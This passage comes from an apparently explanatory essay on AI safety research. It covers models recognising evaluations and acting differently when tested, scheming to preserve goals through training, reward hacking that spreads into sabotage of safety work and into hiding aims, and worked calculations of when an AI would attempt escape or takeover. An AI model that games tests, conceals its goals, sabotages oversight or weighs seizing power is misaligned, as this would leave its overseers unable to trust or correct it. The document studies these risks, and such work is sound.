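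Later training had mixed effects. Between the end of capabilities training and the model's release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of cases in a scenario about falsifying logs, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in one with an impossible coding task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model in the first scenario stopped thinking about oversight or just stopped writing about it.

Since a model can recognise a test without saying so, other researchers ask it directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from evaluations and which came from real use. There were 413 evaluations and 333 records of real use. It scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect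 judgement gives 1.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues built on a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where an AI acts as an agent. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the records and questions differ.

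The scores also depend on which model's conversations represent real use. In a side experiment, all six models tested rated real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and which model had produced a session accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues correct for part of this effect. The scores also measure whether a model can spot a test when asked, and it may not consider the question otherwise.

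Some researchers look inside the model instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity) could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models it covered, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about the difference, but a model may not use it.

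Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models act on the belief that they are being tested. Investigators with tools for reading internal states go through transcripts of its behavioural audits, and a judge scores each one. A transcript counts only if the belief appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts counted for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic says little about how the belief changed those choices.

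OpenAI's models seem to be moving in the same direction. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that models may easily identify an environment as artificial even if the previous generation found it realistic. The true rates may be higher than any of these figures. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

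Models also make the opposite mistake. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test checks whether an agent respects warnings it comes across, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

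The second range is surprisingly high, given that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations. Hsu and Arnesen probably found a higher rate partly because they chose situations resembling their test, which are the kind that would prompt such reasoning.

### What counts as a coin once there is an outside

Suppose the collector does learn that there is a world outside its simulation. "Collect coins" could then mean collecting the simulated objects in its rooms, collecting real gold coins, or increasing the number in memory that goes up whenever it picks up a simulated coin. While it knew only the rooms, it never had to choose among these.

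de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls such a moment an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists. If the agent states its goal in terms of one model and then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it learns quantum physics, its new model may have no clearly defined atoms in it. It can't plan until it decides what its goal refers to.

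de Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal. In the old model, the goal gives a value U(t) to each state t. For each state s of the new model, the agent works out how well it corresponds to each old state and writes this as a set of probabilities, φ(t|s). The value of the new state is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t|s) × U(t)

The translation φ should match states that behave alike, meaning that the same action leads from matching states to matching states and the agent observes the same things in both. The labels on the states don't affect the choice of φ. A computer program searches for the translation with the smallest total mismatch, checking for mismatches in both directions.

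He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, matched the new second and fourth places with the two old middle places, and split the new central place almost evenly between those two. The right-hand end kept a value of 1 and every other place got 0, as most people would expect.

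The collector's case is harder. Matching by behaviour would probably favour simulated coins, because the parts of the computer's memory that represent a coin behave exactly as the coin did. But suppose someone runs a second copy of the simulation on another machine. The old model had no second copy in it, so the old goal doesn't determine whether the coins there count. If they do, a collector that once had forty coins to find could have forty more for every copy, with the number of copies limonly by the computers available to run them. Its goal would then cover much more than before, although nobody has retrained it and its skills are the same.

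An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal, like AIXI's, refers only to its own observations, since these stay the same whatever it learns about their causes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because such an agent may try to manipulate whatever produces its reward.

He calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions don't change, but a confined AI may learn of an outside world by gaining a new sense or action, such as a network connection. The method also needs a designer to write down a precise goal and choose how to translate it, and nobody makes that choice for a trained network. This is a guess, but a language model might lean towards real coins, because it learned the word from people who were mostly writing about those.

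### Holding back in case someone is watching

Learning that there is a world outside its own could also make an AI more cautious. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation might refrain from seizing power, in case whoever runs the simulation rewards restraint or punishes the lack of it. This belief could restrain the AI even if it is actually in the real world.

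It would work much better for some goals than for others. Let p be the probability the AI gives to being in such a simulation, R what it would gain there by holding back, and G what it would gain by seizing power if its world is real. Holding back is the better bet if

p × R > (1 − p) × G

Suppose p is 5%. A collector that wants ten coins and already has them would gain very little by taking over, perhaps extra security worth a tenth of a coin, while the simulators could take away all ten. It should hold back, because its expected loss of 0.5 coins (5% of ten) is greater than its expected gain of 0.095 (95% of 0.1). A collector that wants as many coins as possible might expect to get a million by taking over, so the simulators would have to offer it more than 19 million to hold back.

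The simulators might well be able to reward the AI for holding back if it values simulated coins or a large number in memory, because they can create either with almost no effort. An AI that cares only about real gold coins has no reason to hold back unless it thinks the simulators would give it some. An AI that cares only about the current episode will ignore any reward that comes later.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that R would be worth much to a superintelligence. They see no particular reason why imagined simulators would favour AIs that treat people well, and some might want the opposite. The AI would have to weigh the slim chance that simulators want people treated well against the resources people hold, which it could certainly use. This argument seems right about unknown beings outside the universe, but it is less convincing about a confined AI in an actual test, because the testers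 can switch the AI off and it can try to guess what they want.

Evidence from tests suggests that a model's guess about those wishes matters more than merely thinking about a test. In one scenario, o3 fills in a private survey that will decide what powers it gets later, then has to give a copy to a safety board that will refuse the powers if the answers look too power-seeking. The model reasoned more and more about oversight over training, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the beginning.

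Hsu and Arnesen tested this more directly. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to whether they respected warnings. Telling them the evaluation's correct purpose improved their behaviour substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose made it worse. When models guessed the purpose themselves, Infobae reports, they succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

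A newer model may respond to a much vaguer hint. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

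This kind of restraint depends on the AI believing that somebody will hold its conduct against it. Li and colleagues mention the opposite possibility, that a model behaves badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Such an AI would be most dangerous when it mistook the real world for a test.

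## Estimating how far the AI's goals reach after training

An AI's knowledge of its world limits what it can want, but two AIs with the same knowledge may still want very different amounts. A coin-collecting AI that knows another run will follow this one might still care only about the coins in this run, and a developer who trains it on short episodes would probably hope so. There are reasonable arguments for and against the idea that short episodes produce short-term goals, and experiments so far have tested it only indirectly.

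### Why short training might leave an open-ended goal

Carlsmith points out that goals don't usually come with a time limit. If a developer trains a model on maths problems and allows it five minutes for each, the natural goal for it to learn is something like "solve the problem I've been given". The model has to stop working after five minutes, but it may still care whether anyone ever solves the problem. The developer would have to do something extra to make it indifferent to everything after the fifth minute, and may not know how.

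This argument is more convincing for some goals than for others. Carlsmith also mentions a model that cares whether its answer to a user is honest. Nothing that happens afterwards can make the answer more honest, so this goal gives the model no reason to care about the future, even though it contains no time limit. Goals like "solve the problem" and "collect coins" are more likely to extend beyond an episode because they can still be achieved later.

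The collector may not measure time as its developer does. An episode, in Carlsmith's sense, is a stretch of calendar time, but an agent in a simulated world is more likely to count steps, and a language model might count tokens, the small chunks of text it reads and writes. This "model time" can differ from calendar time when training pauses overnight, a simulation runs at ten times its usual speed, or a user takes a week to reply.

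Suppose an assistant learns in training that it has 100 clicks to finish a job, which takes it ten minutes. In an office where it has to wait a day after each click, 100 clicks would take more than three months, and the assistant might care about its results throughout. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it stops at a boundary in calendar time. That seems right, but the assistant would still run out of clicks, so a limit in model time (here, clicks) can let a goal extend far beyond the episode without making it unbounded.

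Reflection could have a larger effect. A trained system might at first have loose habits and impulses that favour coins rather than a definite goal, and these might be enough for it to score well for most of its training. If it later tried to work out what it wanted overall, it might settle on getting as many coins as possible over all time. Similarly, evolution gave people a jumble of desires, and some of them, after thinking hard about ethics, concluded that they should work for the very distant future.

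Carlsmith describes this possibility but doesn't rely on it. Many people do demanding work without ever reflecting in this way, and those who do reflect often still choose short-term aims. If all of a system's impulses concern the current episode, they may well combine into a goal about that episode. He also worries that AI safety researchers, many of whom care about the very long term, too readily assume that any rational mind would come to care about it too.

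### What training penalises

Training never directly requires a model to care about what happens after the episode, because by definition nothing that happens then affects the training signal. Training also penalises such caring whenever it lowers the model's reward. In Carlsmith's example, the maths model spends its five minutes writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. The letter may improve the chance of a solution, but the model gets a low score because it hasn't solved the problem.

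The penalty only applies when the longer goal changes what the model does, so a coin-collecting model with no chance to trade coins now for coins later loses no reward by wanting coins over all time. Carlsmith says the longer goal could even earn more reward, for example if dropping the time limit made the goal simpler and left the model more capacity for finding coins.

It's also easy to misjudge where the episode ends. Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a game that Carlsmith describes. Each day, an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Taking the point earns 1 more that day, whatever happened the day before. But in the long run, always giving earns 10 points a day, while always taking earns 1. If training optimizes only each day's reward, the agent should learn to take.

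Simple agents trained with policy gradients, a common method that strengthens whichever actions brought reward, learned to take. Q-learning instead estimates how much reward each action tends to bring. With certain settings, agents trained this way learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though the method ignored rewards from later days. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that this happens because an agent that has mostly been giving has also mostly been receiving, which raises its estimate of the reward from giving.

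Choosing among agents can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice the early games to do better in the last one would have an advantage, even if the developer thought of each game as a separate episode. A developer's statement that training used short episodes is therefore weak evidence about how far the AI's goals reach, unless somebody has checked, preferably by experiment, that the training didn't reward doing worse in one episode to do better in another.

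### Offering the collector a trade

Developers can deliberately train against long-term goals instead of waiting for such a goal to reduce the model's reward by accident. For example, they can offer the collector a choice between three coins in this run and ten in the next, and penalise it for choosing the ten. A collector whose goal is to get coins over all time will choose the ten, and training will weaken whatever led it to do so. Carlsmith considers this a real reason for optimism, provided it happens early enough.

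The test has to happen early because it depends on the collector not knowing how its choice will affect training. If the collector understands that choosing the ten coins will lead training to change its goal, it has a reason to take the three. Giving up seven coins once is worthwhile if it keeps a goal that will bring in thousands later. A collector that cares only about the current run will also take the three. Since both behave identically, training has nothing to correct, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the long-term goal has gone.

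Ngo and colleagues make the same point by comparing two versions of a model with a wrong goal. The short-sighted version acts on the goal during training, so training keeps changing the model until it behaves as intended. The far-sighted version behaves as intended from the start, which protects its goal, and acts on that goal once training is over. They suggest that a wrong goal could therefore earn consistently high reward in its broad form even if its narrow form would earn little. If so, penalties would remove narrow wrong goals and leave broad ones.

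The far-sighted version must know enough about its training to see the trap, and it must expect a chance to act on its goal later. Good behaviour must also protect the goal, and Carlsmith doubts that it would. Training keeps adjusting the model even when it scores well, and the goal may shift as a result. The trade could also still work on a model that understands its training but hasn't yet started to behave well for strategic reasons.

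A language model, though, may have hardly any early period to use, because it has read a great deal about machine learning, including how reinforcement learning works, before its own reinforcement learning starts. The trade suits the coin collector much better, because it could learn everything it knows about coins before it learns anything about training.

### Whether training could lengthen a goal

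Carlsmith also considers whether training might create a longer-term goal, as well as fail to remove one. Suppose a model that helps with science has learned to satisfy its own curiosity during the episode, which sometimes costs it reward. Training could fix this by replacing the curiosity with the intended goal, but it could also extend the curiosity beyond the episode. A model that wanted to satisfy its curiosity for years to come would have a reason to score well now, so that its developers would keep it and leave its goal alone.

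Training changes a model in tiny steps and favours a step only if it improves the reward. If a model is curious about the next hour, making it curious about slightly more than an hour gives it no new reason to score well. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family over the next few days. A very small change to his brain seems unlikely to make him devote himself to the distant future.

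He doesn't treat this as decisive, because a network has so many adjustable parts that intuitions about what small changes can produce are unreliable. People have made similar mistakes about whether eyes could evolve. A likelier version might start with a weak long-term drive that arises by chance among many others. If that drive leads to some behaviour that scores well, training could strengthen it gradually, without a sudden change of goal.

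### Training on long episodes

Developers may want to train an AI to work towards distant results. Carlsmith considers two ways of doing this. The more direct one is to make the training episodes long. If an action's reward depends on what has happened by a month later, training penalises a model for ignoring the action's effects over that month.

No training process can reward a model for its effects on distant galaxies trillions of years from now, and a model that neglects its current episode to pursue those effects will get less reward, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a month. So the basic argument against beyond-episode goals applies equally to long and short episodes.

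Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that long episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. His main reason is that a network may have no separate place for its goal, where training could lengthen the goal without changing anything else. A long-term goal would then depend on many habits of thought, such as noticing delayed effects and predicting them well, and training on month-long episodes would build many of those habits. He also has a "very hazy" intuition, which he admits he can't justify, that a model used to caring about a month or a year would more readily come to care about the indefinite future. Simplicity doesn't obviously support this intuition, since "a month" isn't clearly a simpler limit than "five minutes".

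If a model's goal ends with the episode, a longer episode also gives it more time to benefit from seizing control of its reward. Such a model might be hard to distinguish from one whose goal extends far beyond the episode.

In 2023, Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursued goals, understood its own training, and had trained on varied, long-horizon, real-world tasks. By scheming, he meant performing well in training in substantial part to gain power for itself or other AIs later. Scheming requires a goal that extends past the episode, so his probability that such a model has one must be at least as high. The figure is a personal judgement about one kind of training, and he expected shorter tasks to reduce the risk.

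### Rewarding short work for its expected long-term results

Training on long episodes quickly becomes impractical. If a company wants a model that maximises profit over a year, it can't wait a year to reward each attempt. It could instead reward the model today for work that a supervisor expects to raise profit over the year. Carlsmith treats this as a separate case because the episode stays short and the developer deliberately tries to give the model a goal that extends beyond the episode.

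This method might fail and leave the model with a short-term goal, since the model could simply learn to impress the supervisor. Carlsmith thinks the method has a better chance if the supervisor is a good judge and hard to manipulate, because the model might then score best by focusing on profit rather than the supervisor.

If it works, how far ahead the model cares depends on what the supervisor has in mind, not on the length of the episode. But the supervisor's judgement may be too coarse to settle which long-term goal the model learns. For example, a supervisor might correctly judge that the model's work will make the company successful in three years, but be unable to tell whether it will also do a lot of damage to other people. A reward given after three years could take account of the damage. Carlsmith calls the supervisor's assessments "noisier" and thinks this noise raises the risk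 of accidentally instilling a dangerous long-term goal.

MONA uses similar feedback for almost the opposite purpose, to prevent multi-step reward hacking. If Carlsmith is right, the overseer's approval could teach the model to care about the future the overseer has in mind. A developer using MONA would then have to check for a long-term goal as well as reward hacking.

Some long-term work may not depend on either method. Carlsmith notes that developers might build an agent from trained models and give it a year-long objective in words, without training the whole agent on whether it succeeds. Such an agent could still be dangerous, but it would be hard to predict its behavior over the year from training on short episodes.

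### Do goals broaden as ability grows?

Ngo and colleagues go further than Carlsmith and assume that models will learn some broadly-scoped goals as they become more capable. They argue mainly that a model that does well on many unfamiliar tasks must have learned general concepts that still apply to those tasks. Its goals are probably defined in terms of the same concepts, so they should carry over too.

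Simplicity may also favor broader goals, since "follow instructions" is a simpler goal than "follow instructions in English". Yudkowsky argues that increasingly rational agents won't keep to restricted goals. An agent that is almost certain it has succeeded can still raise the probability a little with a bigger plan, as Bostrom's paperclip maker does by checking its 32 paperclips again. An agent that runs only for a short time might still pursue a long-term goal by starting new copies of itself that share the goal, much as people leave projects to their successors.

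Another of their arguments applies even if the model has no general concepts. When a system interacts with the real world, its outputs can change the data it later trains on. For example, a prediction can make itself come true, and an agent can change its supervisors' beliefs in ways that last into later episodes. Ngo and colleagues say these effects are small in existing systems but expect them to grow as more capable systems train on real-world tasks.

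Most of this better supports the claim that a model's goals will cover more situations than the claim that they will reach further into the future. A model that follows instructions in French as well as English has a broader goal in one sense, but that goal may still end once it has replied. The argument from rationality does lead to larger plans, but it assumes an agent that always prefers a slightly higher chance of success, however much effort that takes, and a trained model needn't have that preference.

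The comparison with people who come to seek the approval of strangers is weaker still. It rests on one species, and nobody knows exactly why some humans became so ambitious. Most people care about more of the world than their ancestors did, but still have fairly limited aims. An AI that learned to run a company might similarly plan years ahead without wanting anything like control of the world. Whether its goals would give it reason to seek power is a separate question.

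Ngo and colleagues describe their paper as mainly conceptual analysis and urge caution about phenomena that nobody has cleanly observed. Their claim that goals broaden with ability is therefore best read as a plausible conjecture about future systems.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the classic experiment on the goals an agent learns in training. The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

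The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, moving right had always led to the coin, and moving right was apparently easier to learn than getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

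An agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so later researchers checked how often. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and the small difference could be because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

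When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another group repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Varying the target's position was less effective in a maze game, where the agent learned to go to the top right corner instead of to a piece of cheese. It kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training.

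The agent in CoinRun learned a different goal, but not a more ambitious one. Once it reaches the end of the level, more time or power would not further its goal. The agent that gathered more keys than it could use comes closer to ambition, because it learned to pursue a resource for its own sake, though only the keys in its maze. It routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining boxes, even though this earned no extra reward.

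None of these agents could have shown a beyond-episode goal. They were small networks that chose their moves from screen images, and the tests didn't include any tradeoff between one level and the next. But the experiments support part of the argument for such goals. The goals "coins in this run" and "coins over all time" coincide in training, just as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall did, so training may not determine which one the agent learns.

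The 2% result also suggests that a few well-chosen episodes that separate the two goals could do much to teach an agent the intended one. This is encouraging for the plan to offer the collector a trade early on. However, the CoinRun agent couldn't pretend to want the coin, so we can't use the result to draw conclusions about a model that understands its training.

### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

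Evidence from language models is more recent and more alarming. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examines whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also starts to misbehave in other situations. Researchers call this spread of misbehavior emergent misalignment.

The researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about some ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the program early so that the tests appeared to have passed. In one version, they trained it on invented documents, such as articles and blog posts, that described the tricks. In another, they explained the tricks in its instructions. They then gave the model reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing ones where the tricks worked.

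The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to programming scores. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, about half the time it reasoned privately about hiding its true aims. Working as a coding agent on Anthropic's safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

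After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but continued to misbehave when working as an agent. Preventing the model from cheating worked better, as did using more varied safety training. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

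This last result suggests that the model had learned something about its own character. By cheating when it wasn't supposed to, it learned to act like the kind of AI that breaks rules, and such an AI also lies and sabotages. Cheating with permission didn't teach it this because no rule was broken. If cheating had simply made the model seek reward more strongly, permission should have made little difference.

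Most of these behaviours show broader misconduct, but we can't infer from them how much the model would gain from more time or power. A model can sabotage code without caring what happens tomorrow. The reasoning about hidden aims is closer to evidence of a beyond-episode goal, because there's little point in hiding an aim unless it matters later. But a model playing a villainous AI may write what such characters say in fiction. To show a lasting goal, the model would have to pursue the same aim in different settings and give up reward for it.

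The spread also seems to depend on details of the training. A later attempt to reproduce the spread used four openly available models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. When the instructions described the tricks and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat in most training runs. Misbehaviour beyond cheating also increased, but not consistently. Among the worst of these runs, the overall rates of this wider misbehaviour were about 4% to 6%. The highest rate on a single test was 27%, for an Olmo model in a scenario about framing a colleague.

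When the models learned about the tricks from invented documents instead, both Olmo models cheated and neither GPT-OSS model did. One Olmo run framed the colleague in up to 65% of cases, but that model also behaved somewhat worse in a comparison run with the tricks disabled, so cheating may not explain all of the change. In two of the four models, reading the documents raised misbehaviour even before reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened at Anthropic. Inoculation didn't clearly work, since a prompt that invited cheating went with the highest average rate of misbehaviour. These rates were low and uncertain, however.

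One possible explanation is that the models had only three tricks to learn. A model can memorise that many without learning to cheat in general, and a wider variety might have taught it something broader. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* nevertheless concludes from recent experiments that reward hacking generalises widely. Given the mixed results, that seems too strong as a claim that reward hacking leads to wider misconduct in every kind of model. The results also provide no evidence that cheating makes a model's goals longer-term.

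### Testing how a model values the future

A more direct approach is to ask models to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, as psychologists do with people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) did this with several language models and compared their choices with those of a group of people. It also measured how much a model's choices changed when the prompt encouraged it to think about the future or the present.

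Some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose the later options when the prompt favoured the future. The models that reasoned correctly about this also leaned towards the future when deciding for themselves as AIs. That could be a sign of longer-term goals. But if a sentence in the prompt can change how long a model will wait, its choices may depend more on how it interprets the prompt than on any settled goal. The choices were also hypothetical, so they had no consequences for the model.

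*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) investigates whether a language model has something more stable inside it, a temporal preference that is located in identifiable parts of the network, predicts the model's choices, and changes those choices when researchers alter it. Temporal preference is how much the value an agent places on an outcome depends on when the outcome occurs. The paper separates this from the time horizon, which is the future moment at which the agent judges the results. An agent could judge its results a year from now and still value early gains more than late ones.

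If researchers could find such a preference reliably, they could measure it before and after training on longer episodes. This would test Carlsmith's intuition about long episodes without offering the model a trade that it might identify as a test. They would still need to show that the same preference governs what the model does on real tasks, where waiting has a downside.

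## Calculating when a larger aim becomes worth pursuing

An AI with a goal that reaches far into the future may not act on it for a long time. Trying to gain more usually takes time, may fail, and means giving up something the AI could have now. As the AI becomes more capable, its chance of success can rise and the wait can shorten until the attempt is worthwhile. Its behavior then changes even though its goal has stayed the same. A hypothetical example with the coin collector shows how abrupt this change can be.

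### Twelve coins now or ten thousand later

Suppose the collector can pick up 12 coins now. Alternatively, it can leave them and work on a way out of its rooms, which has a probability p of bringing in 10,000 coins after T months and otherwise brings in nothing. Each month of delay multiplies the value of a coin by d. If d is 1, the collector is perfectly patient, and if d is 0.5, a coin next month is worth half a coin today. The collector goes for the larger prize if

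10,000 × p × d^T > 12

At first the chance of success is 1% and the delay is a year. A patient collector values the prize at 100 coins and tries for it. An impatient one, with d at 0.5, values it at about 0.02 coins and collects the 12 coins instead. Then the impatient collector becomes more capable, which raises its chance of success to 50% and cuts the delay to two months. It now values the prize at 1,250 coins and tries for it, although it is as impatient as before.

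| Chance of success | Delay | d | Value of the prize | What the collector does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 months | 1 | 100 coins | Tries for the prize |
| 1% | 12 months | 0.5 | 0.02 coins | Takes the 12 coins |
| 100% | 12 months | 0.5 | 2.4 coins | Takes the 12 coins |
| 1% | 3 months | 0.5 | 12.5 coins | Tries for the prize |
| 50% | 2 months | 0.5 | 1,250 coins | Tries for the prize |

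Speed matters more than the odds to the impatient collector. It won't pursue 10,000 coins if it has to wait a year for them, even if success is guaranteed, but a 1% chance is enough if the wait is only three months. A developer who counts on a model's impatience should therefore consider how quickly the model could get results at least as carefully as how likely it is to succeed.

### What goes into the calculation

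Carlsmith discusses most of these terms when he asks whether an AI with a beyond-episode goal would have reason to scheme. The chance of success depends on people as well as on the AI, much as a prison's security affects whether prisoners plan an escape. It also depends on how much the AI needs. Being loose on the internet for a while, with people still in charge, would help a good deal with some goals, while others would require a full takeover, which may be far harder.

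He illustrates patience with a model that cares about getting gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year. It has no reason to scheme to escape, however many coins it could get afterwards. He adds that fast AI progress may bring the opportunity sooner, which would have the same effect as the shorter delay in the table.

The formula leaves out how the winnings are shared. Carlsmith imagines that a model at a second-tier company expects a general AI uprising in a few years. The model could survive until then and join in, but many AIs with different values would join too, so it might end up with very little. If the more capable collector had to split its 1,250 coins equally among 100 AIs, it would get 12.5, slightly more than the 12 on the floor. Among 200 AIs, its share would be 6.25, and it would do better to take the 12.

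The amount an AI gives up by waiting can also vary enormously. Carlsmith describes a model that values every paperclip equally and could make a dozen now or 10^70 after a takeover. Such a model would attempt the takeover at almost any odds of success, which philosophers call fanaticism. A model that also wants other things, such as satisfying its curiosity today, gives up more by waiting.

At the other extreme, a collector in an empty room has nothing to lose by trying, so even a prize worth 0.02 coins makes the attempt worthwhile. Stricter confinement lowers an AI's chance of getting out, but if it also deprives the AI of nearly everything it wants, the AI has less to lose by trying.

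Playing along with training may also require the AI to give up very little. Carlsmith compares this to someone who enjoys making widgets, likes good performance reviews, and hopes to give money to charity later. Making widgets serves all three motives, so the charitable one can persist even if it's weak. An AI that already likes most of what training rewards can likewise keep a remote ambition while sacrificing almost nothing, until an opportunity arises that would require it to stop doing the rewarded work.

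### Being useful and being worth the cost

These terms explain why Carlsmith objects to the common inference from "most goals would benefit from power" to "the AI will try to get power". Most people would benefit from a billion dollars, but few try to start a billion-dollar company. Many could pursue their political goals better as President, but few run for office. Yet plenty of people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. For an AI that people can easily stop, seeking power is like trying to start the company, but growing ability could make it more like picking up the cheque.

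This happens less easily if the collector's goal is to have at least one coin. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. Taking the 12 coins gives it 1 for certain, and trying for the prize instead gives it at most p, so it takes the coins even if the prize is 99% likely. It might then go for the prize as insurance against losing them. But if the chance of losing all 12 is only one in a thousand, the insurance is worth at most 0.001, and a slight risk to the coins would outweigh that.

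Many goals lie in between. If a patient collector values a hoard at the square root of the number of coins, 12 coins are worth about 3.5 to it and 10,000 are worth 100. It ignores the 10,000-coin prize at a 1% chance of success and pursues it once the chance exceeds about 3.5%. Such a collector could look content for a long time before its growing ability changed its behavior.

Even the one-coin goal can favour drastic action if the collector can't get any coins where it is, because any chance of a coin is then better than none. Carlsmith makes the same point about a model that wants a single paperclip and can't make one during the episode.

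Bostrom describes an agent that keeps gathering resources to recount its 32 paperclips, which seems to show that a modest goal offers no protection. Carlsmith replies that such stories make most sense for a superintelligence that faces no obstacles. Recounting adds very little compared with making the first paperclip, so an AI would be unlikely to risk the first paperclip to get more resources.

That is convincing while the task is unfinished. Once the paperclips exist, though, an AI that keeps running has nothing more valuable to do than check them, so it may lose little by trying to get help. If people would destroy the paperclips on catching it, it still has a good reason not to try, but if they would only switch it off, it may not.

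### What the power-seeking theorems prove

All of these calculations require knowing the AI's goal. Several "power-seeking theorems" are meant to show that power is worth having for most goals, which would let us predict an AI's behaviour without knowing its goal. The best known are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

They represent the world as a finite set of states, with rules for how an agent's actions take it from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as possible. Later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, which does the same job as d above. The power of a state s is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

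POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In one of their examples, the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to a neighboring state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

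The proof that agents tend to prefer states with more options works by counting. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates it with the maze game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. One of the fruits gets the 10 in four of them, so staying alive is best under most assignments.

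Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose action A leaves the agent with the same options as action B, except for the names of the states, and perhaps some extra options. Then, under some further conditions, A is optimal for at least as many shuffles of any reward function as B is. The result holds for every value of γ, but they acknowledge that few environments have the exact symmetry it requires.

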